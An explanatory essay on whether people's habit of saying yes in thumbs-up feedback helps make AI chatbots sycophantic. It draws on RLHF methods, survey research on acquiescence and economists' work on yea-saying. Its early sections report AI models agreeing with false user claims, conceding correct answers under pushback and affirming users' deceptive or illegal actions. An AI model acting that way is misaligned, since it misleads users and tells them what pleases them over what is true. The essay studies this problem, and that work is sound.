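# Acquiescence bias in yes/no feedback and sycophancy in AI models

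## What do a yes-bias, yes/no feedback and sycophancy have to do with one another?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye, and asks for a comment. One possible reply corrects the user by explaining that nobody could make out any single structure on Earth from that distance. Another agrees, compliments the user on their knowledge and adds details about the Wall. If the user gets the agreeing reply and clicks the thumbs-up button, the company stores the click as a yes, and a later version of the model may learn from it.

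The user said yes to a false reply, perhaps because they enjoyed hearing that they were right, had no way of checking, or say yes to most things. Survey researchers have studied that last habit for decades. They call it acquiescence, the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the question. Economists found something similar in surveys about public goods such as a cleaner river. In a referendum question, also called dichotomous choice, they name a price and ask whether the respondent would vote for it or pay it. Some people say yes for reasons other than being willing to pay, which economists call yea-saying. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The suspicion is that the human habit of saying yes contributes to this tendency.

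### From a click to a changed model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard way to train a chatbot. Engineers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers until it responds to questions itself. They then collect human judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to prompts. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process for ChatGPT. Nobody in this process goes back to ask why a person approved of an answer. If agreeable answers get more approval than accurate ones, the reward model will tend to score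 agreeable answers higher.

The judgements come in two main forms. Binary feedback is a yes/no label on a single answer, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. A pairwise comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. Lambert reports that developers mostly train on rankings, while thumbs up/down ratings are among the most common ways of collecting feedback from the public. Some projects collect more than one kind of judgement. For OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers scored each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the outputs for a prompt.

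Yes/no feedback and comparisons constrain the reward model differently. With yes/no feedback, training fits each answer's score s so that σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which always lies between 0 and 1, matches the chance of a yes. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and a score of 2 to about 88%. With comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B is σ(s_A − s_B). Comparisons therefore constrain only the gap between two answers' scores, whereas yes/no labels constrain the level of each score, which also reflects how readily people click yes in general.

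In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used binary feedback to train a reward model that predicts whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot will receive a heart emoji. They used a million examples and labelled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so they raised the share of positive examples to 10%. A 0 in such data mostly means that somebody read the reply and moved on, whereas a survey respondent who ticks "no" has chosen that answer.

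Human approval is seldom the only influence on the finished model. Han and colleagues combined the heart score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and gave it a much smaller weight than helpfulness. AI judges, which are language models that label or score answers in place of people, now supply many of the labels, and a program can check the results of some mathematics tasks. Some training methods also skip the reward model and learn directly from the labels. Companies do still use clicks, however. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for its GPT-4o update of April 2025. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

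### What counts as sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, define it as "excessive agreement or flattery". Neither definition specifies what counts as unwanted or excessive. More explicitly, a model is sycophantic when it agrees with, validates or praises the user even though the facts or the user's interests call for something else. A reply can be sycophantic without saying anything false, for example if it encourages someone to pursue a reckless plan and leaves out the obvious risk. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise does not require a factual error. It also does not count politeness, warmth or genuine agreement as sycophancy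 by themselves.

Researchers still disagree about how to define sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, while 12 dealt with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed widely over which behaviours count as sycophancy. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark built on factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one built on personal advice.

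Sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise need separate treatment because feedback might reward one without rewarding the other. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user says they believe that 18 − 12 = 5. A reply that gives 5 as the answer is sycophantic agreement, while one that compliments the user is sycophantic praise. A single reply can do both.

Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants from 2023 with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The worst, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are out of date, but Cheng and colleagues found that 11 more recent ones affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality.

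A rater's approval and a model's sycophancy are easy to confuse because both can be called agreement. A rater who approves of a reply agrees with the model, while a sycophantic model agrees with the user. A user who clicks thumbs-up on the correction about the Great Wall has agreed with a model that disagreed with them. A rater who says yes to everything approves of corrections and flattery alike, so their labels don't favour flattery. The effect of a yes-bias on sycophancy therefore depends largely on whether the excess yes labels are equally likely for every answer (a uniform yes-bias) or more likely for some kinds of answer than for others (a response-dependent yes-bias).

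Separately, language models can lean towards yes or no when they answer questions themselves. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for acquiescence, which models might have learned from human text, in English, German and Polish, and found that the models leaned towards "no" in English. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards yes and others towards no. These leanings matter when an AI judge supplies the labels, but they are not evidence about human raters.

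### Three reasons for an undeserved yes

Acquiescence is a response to the question, so an acquiescent rater who answers yes to "Is this answer accurate?" would also tend to answer yes to "Is this answer inaccurate?" *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) lists it among the shortcuts that respondents take when answering carefully takes too much effort, and notes that yes/no formats can encourage it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also answer without having any opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In that study, removing highly inconsistent raters from AI feedback data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The study measured inconsistency rather than yes-saying, so the figure supports a general worry about labels that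 express no settled judgement but does not establish acquiescence.

A deferential rater accepts the claim in an answer because they cannot check it or do not bother to. Asked the opposite question, this rater would say no, which is consistent with their first response. If the claim is false, both responses are sincere but wrong. Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating deference. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to each, one that argued persuasively for the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. Five crowd workers judged each pair without access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Acquiescence cannot account for their errors, because they were choosing between two replies rather than answering yes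 or no. They also were not the users whose beliefs the replies addressed, although some may have shared those beliefs.

A preference for agreement makes raters like an answer more because it agrees with them or praises them, and this can happen even when they know the facts. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes research in which participants consistently rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and more trustworthy. If people use the thumbs-up button in the same way, their feedback will favour sycophancy even without a yes-bias.

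Only acquiescence is a yes-bias in the survey researcher's sense, and it is the only one that the standard survey corrections address. Reverse keying asks some raters the opposite question, so a habitual yes counts towards one judgement for some raters and the opposite judgement for others. An item-specific question asks about the quality itself ("How accurate is this answer?"), which leaves the rater no statement to agree with. Neither correction would do much about a rater who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because that rater will call the false reply very accurate and deny that it is inaccurate. Correcting deference seems to require sources, time or expertise.

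Another possible remedy for the preference for agreement is to have someone other than the user rate the replies. Lambert raises this as an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, but sees a practical difficulty. In a long conversation the next message has to follow at once, so the person who writes the prompts more or less has to judge the replies too. An outside rater may also know less about what the user needed.

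### Paid raters and people who click when they like

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the feedback data for the most popular models. A paid rater sees a defined question, follows written instructions and normally has to answer before moving on. Eckman and colleagues compare this to filling in a web survey, with some differences. Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves and finish when the questions run out, whereas labelers judge outside material, one similar item after another, often for as long as they choose to continue. Eckman and colleagues suspect that boredom and fatigue could increase acquiescence over such a session.

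Ordinary users, by contrast, don't have to answer and can easily ignore the buttons. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a conversation warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports a similar pattern for thumbs. Users tend to skip the button when the model asks a clarifying question and to click it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. These closing clicks may be little more than a way to say thanks and goodbye.

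The survey analogy thus fits a paid rater with a yes/no form far better than it fits a user who happens to press a button. Users may still give plenty of undeserved approval, but preference for agreement and the timing of clicks seem likelier causes than acquiescence. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a review of human feedback, notes that people who train learning agents give much more positive feedback than negative, but such a surplus does not establish acquiescence or rule it out, because it could also reflect good performance, kindness or habit.

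### The hypothesis and its tests

The hypothesis makes three claims, and any of them could be false on its own. The first is that people who judge AI answers with a yes or no say yes more often than the answers deserve, as survey respondents do. The second is that this bias is stronger for answers that agree with or flatter the user. The third is that training on the resulting labels makes models more sycophantic than training on more accurate labels would.

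The most direct evidence that a yes-bias affects feedback on AI answers would be raters who approve of an answer under one wording and also say yes to the opposite wording. To show that the bias favors sycophantic answers, researchers would need to measure this inconsistency separately for sycophantic and corrective answers and find it larger for the sycophantic ones. To show that the bias makes models more sycophantic through training, they would need to compare two models that differ only in whether the yes-bias was removed from their labels, and find more sycophancy in the model trained on the uncorrected labels. A rise in sycophancy after training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback would be weaker evidence, because deference and a preference for agreement could also cause it.

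Evidence against the hypothesis would include raters who answer opposite questions consistently, a uniform excess of yes labels, or equally strong sycophancy in models that learned only from comparisons. Sycophancy that appears before any approval labels are used would also limit how much the hypothesis can explain. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 openly available checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from five model families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every checkpoint after further training began. That points to something in the later training, which starts with written example answers and adds preferences afterwards. Sharma and colleagues likewise saw sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement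 learning, and concluded that the earlier stages probably contribute.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer a rival explanation that does not involve approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they argue that models generally revise their answers based on what they read during a conversation, and that they give a user's assertion more weight than the evidence behind it warrants. In their tests, models also shifted towards claims from external sources, and still deferred to users when no approval was at stake. If they are right, some factual sycophancy would remain even if the labels were perfectly honest. Feedback could still play a role, though, since training on approval could be one reason models give users' claims too much weight.

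## How strong is the yes-bias in ordinary surveys, and what causes it?

The suspicion about AI feedback is based on the premise that survey respondents say yes too often. A large share of yes answers doesn't prove this, because most respondents may agree with the statement, so researchers use reverse keying.

### Asking the question both ways

Suppose researchers want to know how many people believe a false news story from 2016. They show a random half of their sample the statement "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other half "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". Answering "true" to the first statement or "false" to the second counts as believing the story. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same share of believers. If 30% seem to believe the story under the first wording and 20% under the second, the 10-point gap is the estimate of acquiescence.

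Both wordings contribute to that gap, because an automatic "true" adds a believer under the first and removes one under the second. If the two effects are equally large, the real share of believers in the example is 25%, and each wording is off by 5 points, half the gap. Statistical corrections for acquiescence use the same reasoning.

A 10-point gap could arise because one respondent in ten answered "true" to everything and the rest had no bias, or because the whole sample leaned slightly towards "true". People who choose between true and false by tossing a coin don't add to the gap, because their errors cancel out on average.

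The method needs real opposites, which can be hard to write. The standard work on the subject is Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), which has a chapter called "The Acquiescence Quagmire". Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) describes one of its examples, a pair of statements from 1960. The first was that it was hardly fair to bring children into the world, and the second was that children born today had a wonderful future. A sensible person could reject both, and people who do so shrink the measured gap. A poor pair of opposites can therefore hide acquiescence, as well as make it appear where there is none.

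Schuman and Presser ran a survey experiment with two statements about the causes of crime. One blamed individuals more than social conditions, and the other was the reverse. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that 59.6% agreed with the first but only 43.2% disagreed with the second, a gap of 16.4 points. Anyone who blamed both equally had reason to disagree with both statements, which would have made the gap smaller.

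Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, compiled many such comparisons. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion and 42% disagreed with its opposite, a gap of 10 points. In seven studies that put both versions to the same people, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the equivalent gap, here 12 points. Krosnick put the average effect at about 10% and found it comparable for agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no questions.

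### Rumours and political facts

The largest recent set of reverse-keyed questions comes from the political scientists Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025). In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions, many from earlier studies, about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts. For each question, they randomly assigned respondents to see either the original or a negated version.

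In 52 of the 53 cases, more people endorsed the belief when answering yes meant endorsing it. For example, one question asked about the letter the FBI director sent to Congress shortly before the 2016 election about newly found Hillary Clinton emails. With the original wording, 64% of respondents seemed to believe that the director had alerted Congress, compared with 22% with the negated wording. The exception was a question about government planning of the September 11 attacks, where endorsement was 12.5 points higher when answering no meant endorsing the belief.

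Gaps of this size can change what people conclude about a country from a survey. With the original wording, 24% of American respondents agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly. Only 12% disagreed with the reversed statement, that regular people do not need to be violent. A newspaper could report either figure as the share of Americans who condone election violence.

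To check whether clumsy negations produced the gaps, Hill and Roberts looked separately at 35 questions where the negation only added or removed the word "not", with small changes of tense. All 35 showed a gap in the expected direction. The bias also persisted when respondents were paid for correct answers.

### A coding error and a better panel

Older research had found more acquiescence among people with less education, and Hill and Roberts at first reported the same. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, found that a data error had produced Hill and Roberts's result. For 14 of the 2,055 respondents, the survey company had no valid education level and had entered −3105 instead. The analysis treated education as a numeric scale with eight steps, so these 14 extreme values had an outsized influence on the estimated link between education and acquiescence.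 Without these respondents, the link reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees appeared to be the most acquiescent. Hill and Roberts published a correction, in which they called the reversal surprising and noted that their main results still held.

Cruz and colleagues suspected that some of the people who reported postgraduate degrees did not have them. They repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people on the original platform, Lucid (now part of Cint), and 3,036 on Bovitz–Forthright, a better panel that let them check each person's stated education against the company's records. The average gap between the two wordings was 14.7 points in Hill and Roberts's original data, 11.7 in the new Lucid survey, and 4.9 on Bovitz–Forthright. If the bias is symmetric, the error on a single question is half the gap, or only about 2.5 points on the better panel.

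The link with education appeared again on Lucid but not on the better panel. Fraud and inattention explain this well. Survey takers can have a financial reason to claim a rare characteristic such as a postgraduate degree. Because few people have one, even a small number of false claims can make up a noticeable part of the group, and somebody who lies about a degree to get paid probably doesn't read the questions carefully. In the original data, self-described postgraduates were also the most likely to endorse both false stories that suited Democrats and those that suited Republicans, which is hard to explain by political conviction.

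Cruz and colleagues tested two other explanations. Educated people might remember political events vaguely and trust the details in the question, in which case the pattern should fade for recent, well-known stories, such as the 2024 rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. On Lucid, the question about this rumour showed a gap of nearly 25 points, but only among self-described postgraduates. On the better panel, there was no significant gap at any level of education. Educated people might also be less willing to admit that they are unsure, so the experimenters randomly offered or withheld a "not sure" option. With or without that option, more educated people on the better panel were not more likely to acquiesce.

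Even among the Lucid respondents who passed every attention check, a question that only a careful reader gets right, a weak link between education and acquiescence remained. Both panels answered the same questions in the same month, so the difference between 11.7 and 4.9 points mostly reflects who was answering. The careless respondents must have leaned towards yes, since purely random clicks would have cancelled out.

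### Why people say yes

Schuman and Presser distinguished three possible causes of acquiescence: a personality trait, a difference in status between the respondent and the researcher, and a rule of thumb for questions that people don't know how to answer. Krosnick reviewed the evidence for each and developed the third into a broader theory about effort.

Acquiescence seems to be only partly a trait, because people who say yes too often are only somewhat consistent across topics and over the years. Krosnick reports that a person's tendency to agree correlates at about 0.75 with their tendency a month later, but at only about 0.35 after four years. Between sets of questions on different subjects, the average correlation is 0.34 for agree/disagree questions and 0.16 for yes/no questions, which means that one set accounts for about 12% and less than 3% of the variation in the other, respectively.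 People also acquiesce more consistently on questions that are close together in a questionnaire, which suggests that a passing mood plays some part.

The status explanation is that people agree out of courtesy and respect towards a higher-status researcher or interviewer. It predicts more acquiescence among respondents of lower social status, but about as many studies have failed to find that pattern as have found it. It also predicts more acquiescence when the interviewer is in the room, but Holbrook, Green and Krosnick found more by telephone in the three national experiments reported in *Telephone Versus Face to Face Interviewing*. Hill and Roberts also measured large gaps in online surveys, which have no interviewer. Social pressure may still matter in some conversations. In *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews* (2025), Conrad and colleagues studied interviews in which researchers ask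 people how they understood a survey question. Asking directly about a particular interpretation seemed to encourage people to affirm it, especially younger and less educated people.

The third explanation has the most support. Krosnick divides careful answering into four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgement and choosing a response. Tired or unmotivated people settle for a good enough answer, which psychologists call satisficing. In the mild form, they start with reasons to agree, as most people do, and stop before looking for reasons to disagree. In the strong form, they skip the search and the judgement and say yes because agreeing is polite. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a related account, in which people automatically accept a statement as they read it and need a second, effortful step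 to reject it.

This account predicts more acquiescence when a question is hard, when people are tired, and when they have less skill or energy for the task. Krosnick cites studies that confirm each of these predictions. The account also predicts more acquiescence on topics that matter less to people, since they should have less reason to make an effort, but that pattern doesn't appear.

The yes-bias may come more from not knowing the answer than from not trying. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, recalls that psychologists first thought of acquiescence as a tendency to agree with items that people don't know how to answer. Hill and Roberts found larger gaps in China than in the United States, perhaps because many of the rumours concerned American politics and were unfamiliar there. Their payments for correct answers also fit this explanation, since payment can encourage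 effort but can't supply facts that respondents never knew. A result from Cruz and colleagues fits less well, because on the better panel the gap was largest when respondents could choose "not sure", which should have given doubtful people an alternative to yes.

The cause of yes-bias affects how it would distort AI feedback. A general habit of agreeing would make raters approve of every kind of answer a little too often (a uniform yes-bias), whereas saying yes when in doubt would inflate approval most for the answers that are hardest to judge (a response-dependent yes-bias). The survey evidence favours the second pattern, though applying it to AI feedback is an inference.

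### The case that it matters little

Many psychologists came to think that the problem was exaggerated. Leonard Rorer made the best-known case in *The Great Response-Style Myth* (1965). According to *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), the main argument of such critics is that different measures of acquiescence barely correlate with one another. If someone acquiesces on one test but not the next, it makes little sense to call that person an acquiescer. In the textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1978), Nunnally also judged the agreement tendency to be "of very little importance" for measures of personality and attitudes.

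Krosnick's low correlations give Rorer considerable support. But they are evidence against a stable trait, and a reverse-keyed experiment can detect yes-bias without one because it compares the averages of two random groups. Those averages can differ even if different people say yes too readily each time.

The strength of the bias also depends on the questionnaire. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* concludes that the bias was a major factor in questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes but not in the MMPI, a widely used personality test. Kalton and Schuman similarly wrote that the effect seemed unimportant in psychological testing but perhaps not in social surveys. The authoritarianism scales used ambiguous statements and scored agreement with every one as authoritarian. Angus Campbell and colleagues had already warned in *The American Voter* in 1960 that this could make less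 educated people look more authoritarian when they were only more inclined to agree.

The most relevant null result for AI feedback comes from website ratings, which are also judgements of a product that somebody has just used. For *When Designing Usability Questionnaires, Does It Hurt to Be Positive?* (2011), Sauro and Lewis took a standard questionnaire that mixes favourable and unfavourable statements and wrote a version with only favourable ones. They had 213 online workers complete two tasks on a website and then rate it. If people agreed too readily, the all-favourable version should have produced higher scores, but Sauro and Lewis found no sign of that. In a later test, 200 IBM employees rated car insurance websites, half by agreeing or disagreeing with statements and half by answering item-specific questions. Twelve of 14 comparisons showed no significant difference, and in the other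 two the agreement format produced lower scores.

People who have just found a website easy or hard to use have an opinion of it and don't need to guess, so the null result fits the view that acquiescence comes from uncertainty. But a bias of two or three points would probably have gone unnoticed, because with 100 IBM employees per version, the margin of error on a usability score from 0 to 100 was about six points either way.

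*Do people have a tendency to agree on anonymous surveys administered online?* (Sadurska, 2021) likewise found little acquiescence among 703 people who took a personality test. Most of their surplus agreement was with flattering statements, either because people like to look good or because the statements were true of them. After allowing for this, people still agreed more by an average of 0.2 points on a scale from −3 to 3, or 3.3% of its range. Sadurska calls that minimal, but a shift of that size in each of two opposite wordings would create a gap of nearly 7% of the range, slightly more than Cruz and colleagues measured on their better panel. Some of this extra agreement may also be accurate, since even neutral statements can describe most people correctly.

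### What the size depends on

Sceptics of the yes-bias and believers in it disagree less than they seem to, because they have mostly studied different people answering different questions. Careful respondents who know the subject show a bias of a few points or none. Careless respondents, obscure topics and ambiguous statements can raise it above ten points, and above forty on single questions.

People show some yes-bias even when they already have an opinion. The polling firm YouGov tested this with British support for Ukraine, a topic on which people already held fairly firm views. When asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help, 22% agreed, as did 24% when the question read "agree or disagree". Only 17% chose "too little" when asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, though the added middle option may explain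 part of that drop. Slanted wording had a much larger effect in a separate YouGov experiment, where it moved support for leaving the European Convention on Human Rights by 18 points and support for staying by 13.

How much the bias distorts a result also depends on how many people would truthfully answer yes. Suppose that 5% of respondents say yes to everything and that 1% of the others believe a rumour. About 6% will then appear to believe it, but roughly five in six of those yes answers will come from the people who say yes to everything. If half the population believed the rumour, the same 5% would hardly change the result.

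The size of the bias can also depend on whether the respondent likes what the statement implies. Hill and Roberts found a larger gap on news stories that suited the respondent's own political side, particularly for widely reported fake stories. Sincere partisan belief can't explain this by itself, because a convinced believer would say "true" to the story and "false" to its negation, which adds nothing to the gap. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a yes-bias in favour of welcome claims, and the result held after the education data were corrected. But it comes from the 2020 Lucid survey, which also produced the spurious link with education.

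## What have economists learned about yes answers to a stated price?

Surplus yes answers distort percentages in opinion surveys, and they also distort sums of money, sometimes very large ones, when economists ask people about prices. Suppose that an oil spill kills thousands of seabirds. Fishermen can work out their losses from market prices, but many people who never visit the coast also care about the birds, and that concern has no market price. To put a value on it, economists describe a programme that would prevent such damage and ask people in a survey what they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation.

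### How votes become a value

In the early 1990s, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to decide whether such surveys could support claims against companies that spill oil. It appointed a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel included Howard Schuman, a survey researcher who had studied acquiescence with Stanley Presser. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) recommended the referendum question, which asks people to vote for or against a programme at a stated price.

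The panel preferred asking for a yes or no to a stated price over asking people for the most they would pay. People rarely have to put a figure on a public good, so the figures they give may depend on trivial details of the survey. Anyone who takes the question seriously can also name a huge sum to make a point, with no consequences for themselves. A vote on a tax is more familiar, and a person who would not pay the stated price has no strategic reason to say yes. But Arrow and colleagues noted that respondents might still feel pressure to give the "good" answer, especially if they think the interviewer would like a yes.

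One vote reveals only whether a person values the programme above or below one price. Researchers therefore show different prices to different people at random and observe how the share of yes answers falls as the price rises. Suppose that 60% would really pay $10, 40% would pay $50, 20% would pay $100 and 5% would pay $200. The 20% of people who would pay $10 but not $50 are worth at least $10 each, the 20% who would pay $50 but not $100 are worth at least $50 each, and so on. Adding these up gives a lower bound on the average value:

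0.20 × $10 + 0.20 × $50 + 0.15 × $100 + 0.05 × $200 = $37

Economists call this the Turnbull estimate. It is deliberately cautious, since it counts nobody as willing to pay more than the highest price in the survey.

### What a few yea-sayers do to the average

Now suppose that some respondents say yes to any price and the rest answer truthfully. If a is the share who always say yes, then

observed yes share = a + (1 − a) × true yes share.

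With a at 15%, the example changes as follows. The last two columns show how much each price adds to the estimated average.

| Price | True yes share | Observed yes share | Adds to true average | Adds to observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60% | 66% | $2.00 | $1.70 |
| $50 | 40% | 49% | $10.00 | $8.50 |
| $100 | 20% | 32% | $15.00 | $12.75 |
| $200 | 5% | 19.25% | $10.00 | $38.50 |
| Total | | | $37.00 | $61.45 |

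The estimate rises by two thirds, and the whole increase comes from the highest price. At $10 most people would have said yes anyway, so the yea-sayers add only 6 points. At $200 they add more than 14 points, and the calculation counts each of those extra people as willing to pay $200. Ordinary surveys had a similar problem with rare beliefs, where a few habitual yes answers could outnumber the sincere ones.

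In this model, the observed average is (1 − a) times the true average plus a times the highest price. The researcher's choice of highest price therefore partly determines the observed average. If the survey also included a price of $1,000 that nobody would really pay, the true lower bound would stay at $37, but the observed one would rise to about $181.

When the share of people answering yes stays high and falls slowly at high prices, economists call the pattern a fat tail. In *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, Parsons and Myers (2016) tried to find where the tail ends. They asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware to vote on a programme to protect the red knot, a migratory shorebird, in return for a one-time tax. The tax ranged from $25 to $10,000. About 30% to 40% voted yes at amounts between $200 and $500, and 23% voted yes at $10,000.

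The lower-bound average was $2,254 per household with all the prices included, or more than $15 billion for the two states, but it would have been $102 per household with $200 as the highest price. Parsons and Myers, who calculated that the average household gives about $4 to wildlife conservation, did not believe their own estimate. Only 12% of respondents had heard of the red knot before the survey. The median, the price that half of the respondents would accept, was $89 whichever price Parsons and Myers treated as the highest, but adding up everyone's losses requires the average.

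Most surveys stop at lower prices, which hides the problem. In about 60% of the 86 studies that Parsons and Myers reviewed, at least one version of the survey had 20% or more of respondents accept the highest price. For *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation* (2024), Whitehead, Haab and colleagues reconstructed 120 data sets from 51 articles and found that, on average, 23% of respondents said yes to the highest price.

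### Are the people in the tail yea-sayers?

A fat tail is consistent with some people saying yes to any price, but it does not prove that they do. A few respondents may be rich and care a great deal about birds. Others may have disbelieved the stated price and voted on a different one. Parsons and Myers found that a third of the people shown $10,000 expected to pay less. Replacing the stated prices with the prices people said they had expected lowered the average from $2,254 to $1,508, so disbelief explains part of the tail, but much of it remains.

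Some economists have tried to measure the share of yea-sayers directly. Cook (1999), in *A New Psychological Approach to Dichotomous Choice CVM*, reports that Barbara Kanninen estimated it at 20% in a survey from 1995. Respondents saw a second price after answering the first, higher if they had said yes and lower if they had said no. A second question gives more information per person, but its answer may not express the same value as the first. Cameron and Quiggin, in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the two values were highly correlated but "definitely not identical", and that treating them as identical could severely distort the result. Kanninen's 20% is therefore better treated as one model's estimate from one survey than as a general rate of yea-saying.

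Caudill, Groothuis and Whitehead (2006), in *Testing for Hypothetical Bias in Contingent Valuation*, looked for hidden groups among people who gave the same answer. They used a survey of 915 people about water quality in the Catawba River in the Carolinas, in which 68% had accepted prices between $5 and $250. Using a statistical model, they split the yes answers into two groups, about 26% and 42% of the sample, but could not split the no answers. Wealth and environmental commitment distinguished one of the yes groups, both in this survey and in a smaller one about wetlands in Michigan. Caudill and colleagues suggest that the other group would not actually pay. That is plausible, but nobody in either survey had to pay, so the model shows that people say yes for different reasons but not which of them would have paid.

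Another approach is to ask the same people, after they have voted, for the most they would pay. Ready and colleagues did this in 1996, according to Cook, and found that 22% of respondents named a maximum below the price they had just accepted, while 2.4% were inconsistent in the other direction. This is closer than a fat tail to the reverse-keyed experiments in ordinary surveys, because it shows people contradicting their own yes. But it doesn't show which answer was wrong, since people may also understate what they would pay when they have to name a figure.

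The same doubt affects comparisons between separate groups. For *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies*, Bateman, Langford and colleagues (1995) interviewed nearly 2,900 people, mostly visitors, in the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland that the sea threatened to flood. One group named the most they would pay in extra tax over the coming year, and the average was £67. In another group, each person voted on a single price between £1 and £500, and the average estimated from their votes was about £140.

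Yea-saying would produce this gap, but so would understatement in the first group, since people who expect the government to pay anyway have a reason to name a low figure. Bateman and colleagues concluded that economic and psychological motives probably both played a part. They also found clear signs of anchoring, in which people who are unsure of a value take the stated price as a hint. After the vote, the interviewer raised or lowered the price twice and then asked for a maximum. They estimated that doubling the first price raised that maximum by about 30%. Anchoring differs from yea-saying because a low first price can lower the value people give.

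### Supporting the cause without paying

Many explanations of yea-saying start from the fact that the question allows only two answers. Somebody who wants to save a species but can't spare $500 may feel that a no is a vote against the species. A person asked to name an amount can show support more easily, with any sum above zero. Cook adds that most people place some small value on the good. If they haven't worked out how much, a no can seem more clearly wrong than a yes.

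In *Yea-Saying in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Blamey, Bennett and Morrison (1999) proposed a "dissonance-minimising" format to relieve this discomfort by letting respondents support the cause but refuse the price. They compared it with the standard yes/no question and with a format that offered more than two answers, and described the new format's results as encouraging.

Cook tested a related version by post in the Australian state of Victoria, which has open gold-mining pits. The 2,000 questionnaires varied at random in format, in price (five amounts from $2 to $50), and in whether the proposed project would restore one site or 21. The standard format asked for a yes or no to the price. The other format first asked whether the respondent supported the project in principle, then offered a list of answers to the payment question, each of which counted as a yes or a no.

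The new format made the most difference at high prices, as the model of yea-saying predicts. For the large project, 51% accepted $20 or $50 with the standard format, compared with 36% with the new format. At $2 or $5, 74% accepted with the standard format and 68% with the new one. The project's estimated average was $66 with the standard format and $32 with the new one.

That halving is uncertain because it depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond the highest price that anyone saw. With a different standard curve, cut off at $100, the averages were $46 and $44. The two formats gave nearly the same average for the small project, and the overall difference between formats was not statistically significant for either project. About a hundred questionnaires went out for each combination of price, project and format, and roughly half came back, so only a very large effect would have been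 detectable. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that people say yes to a price to express approval.

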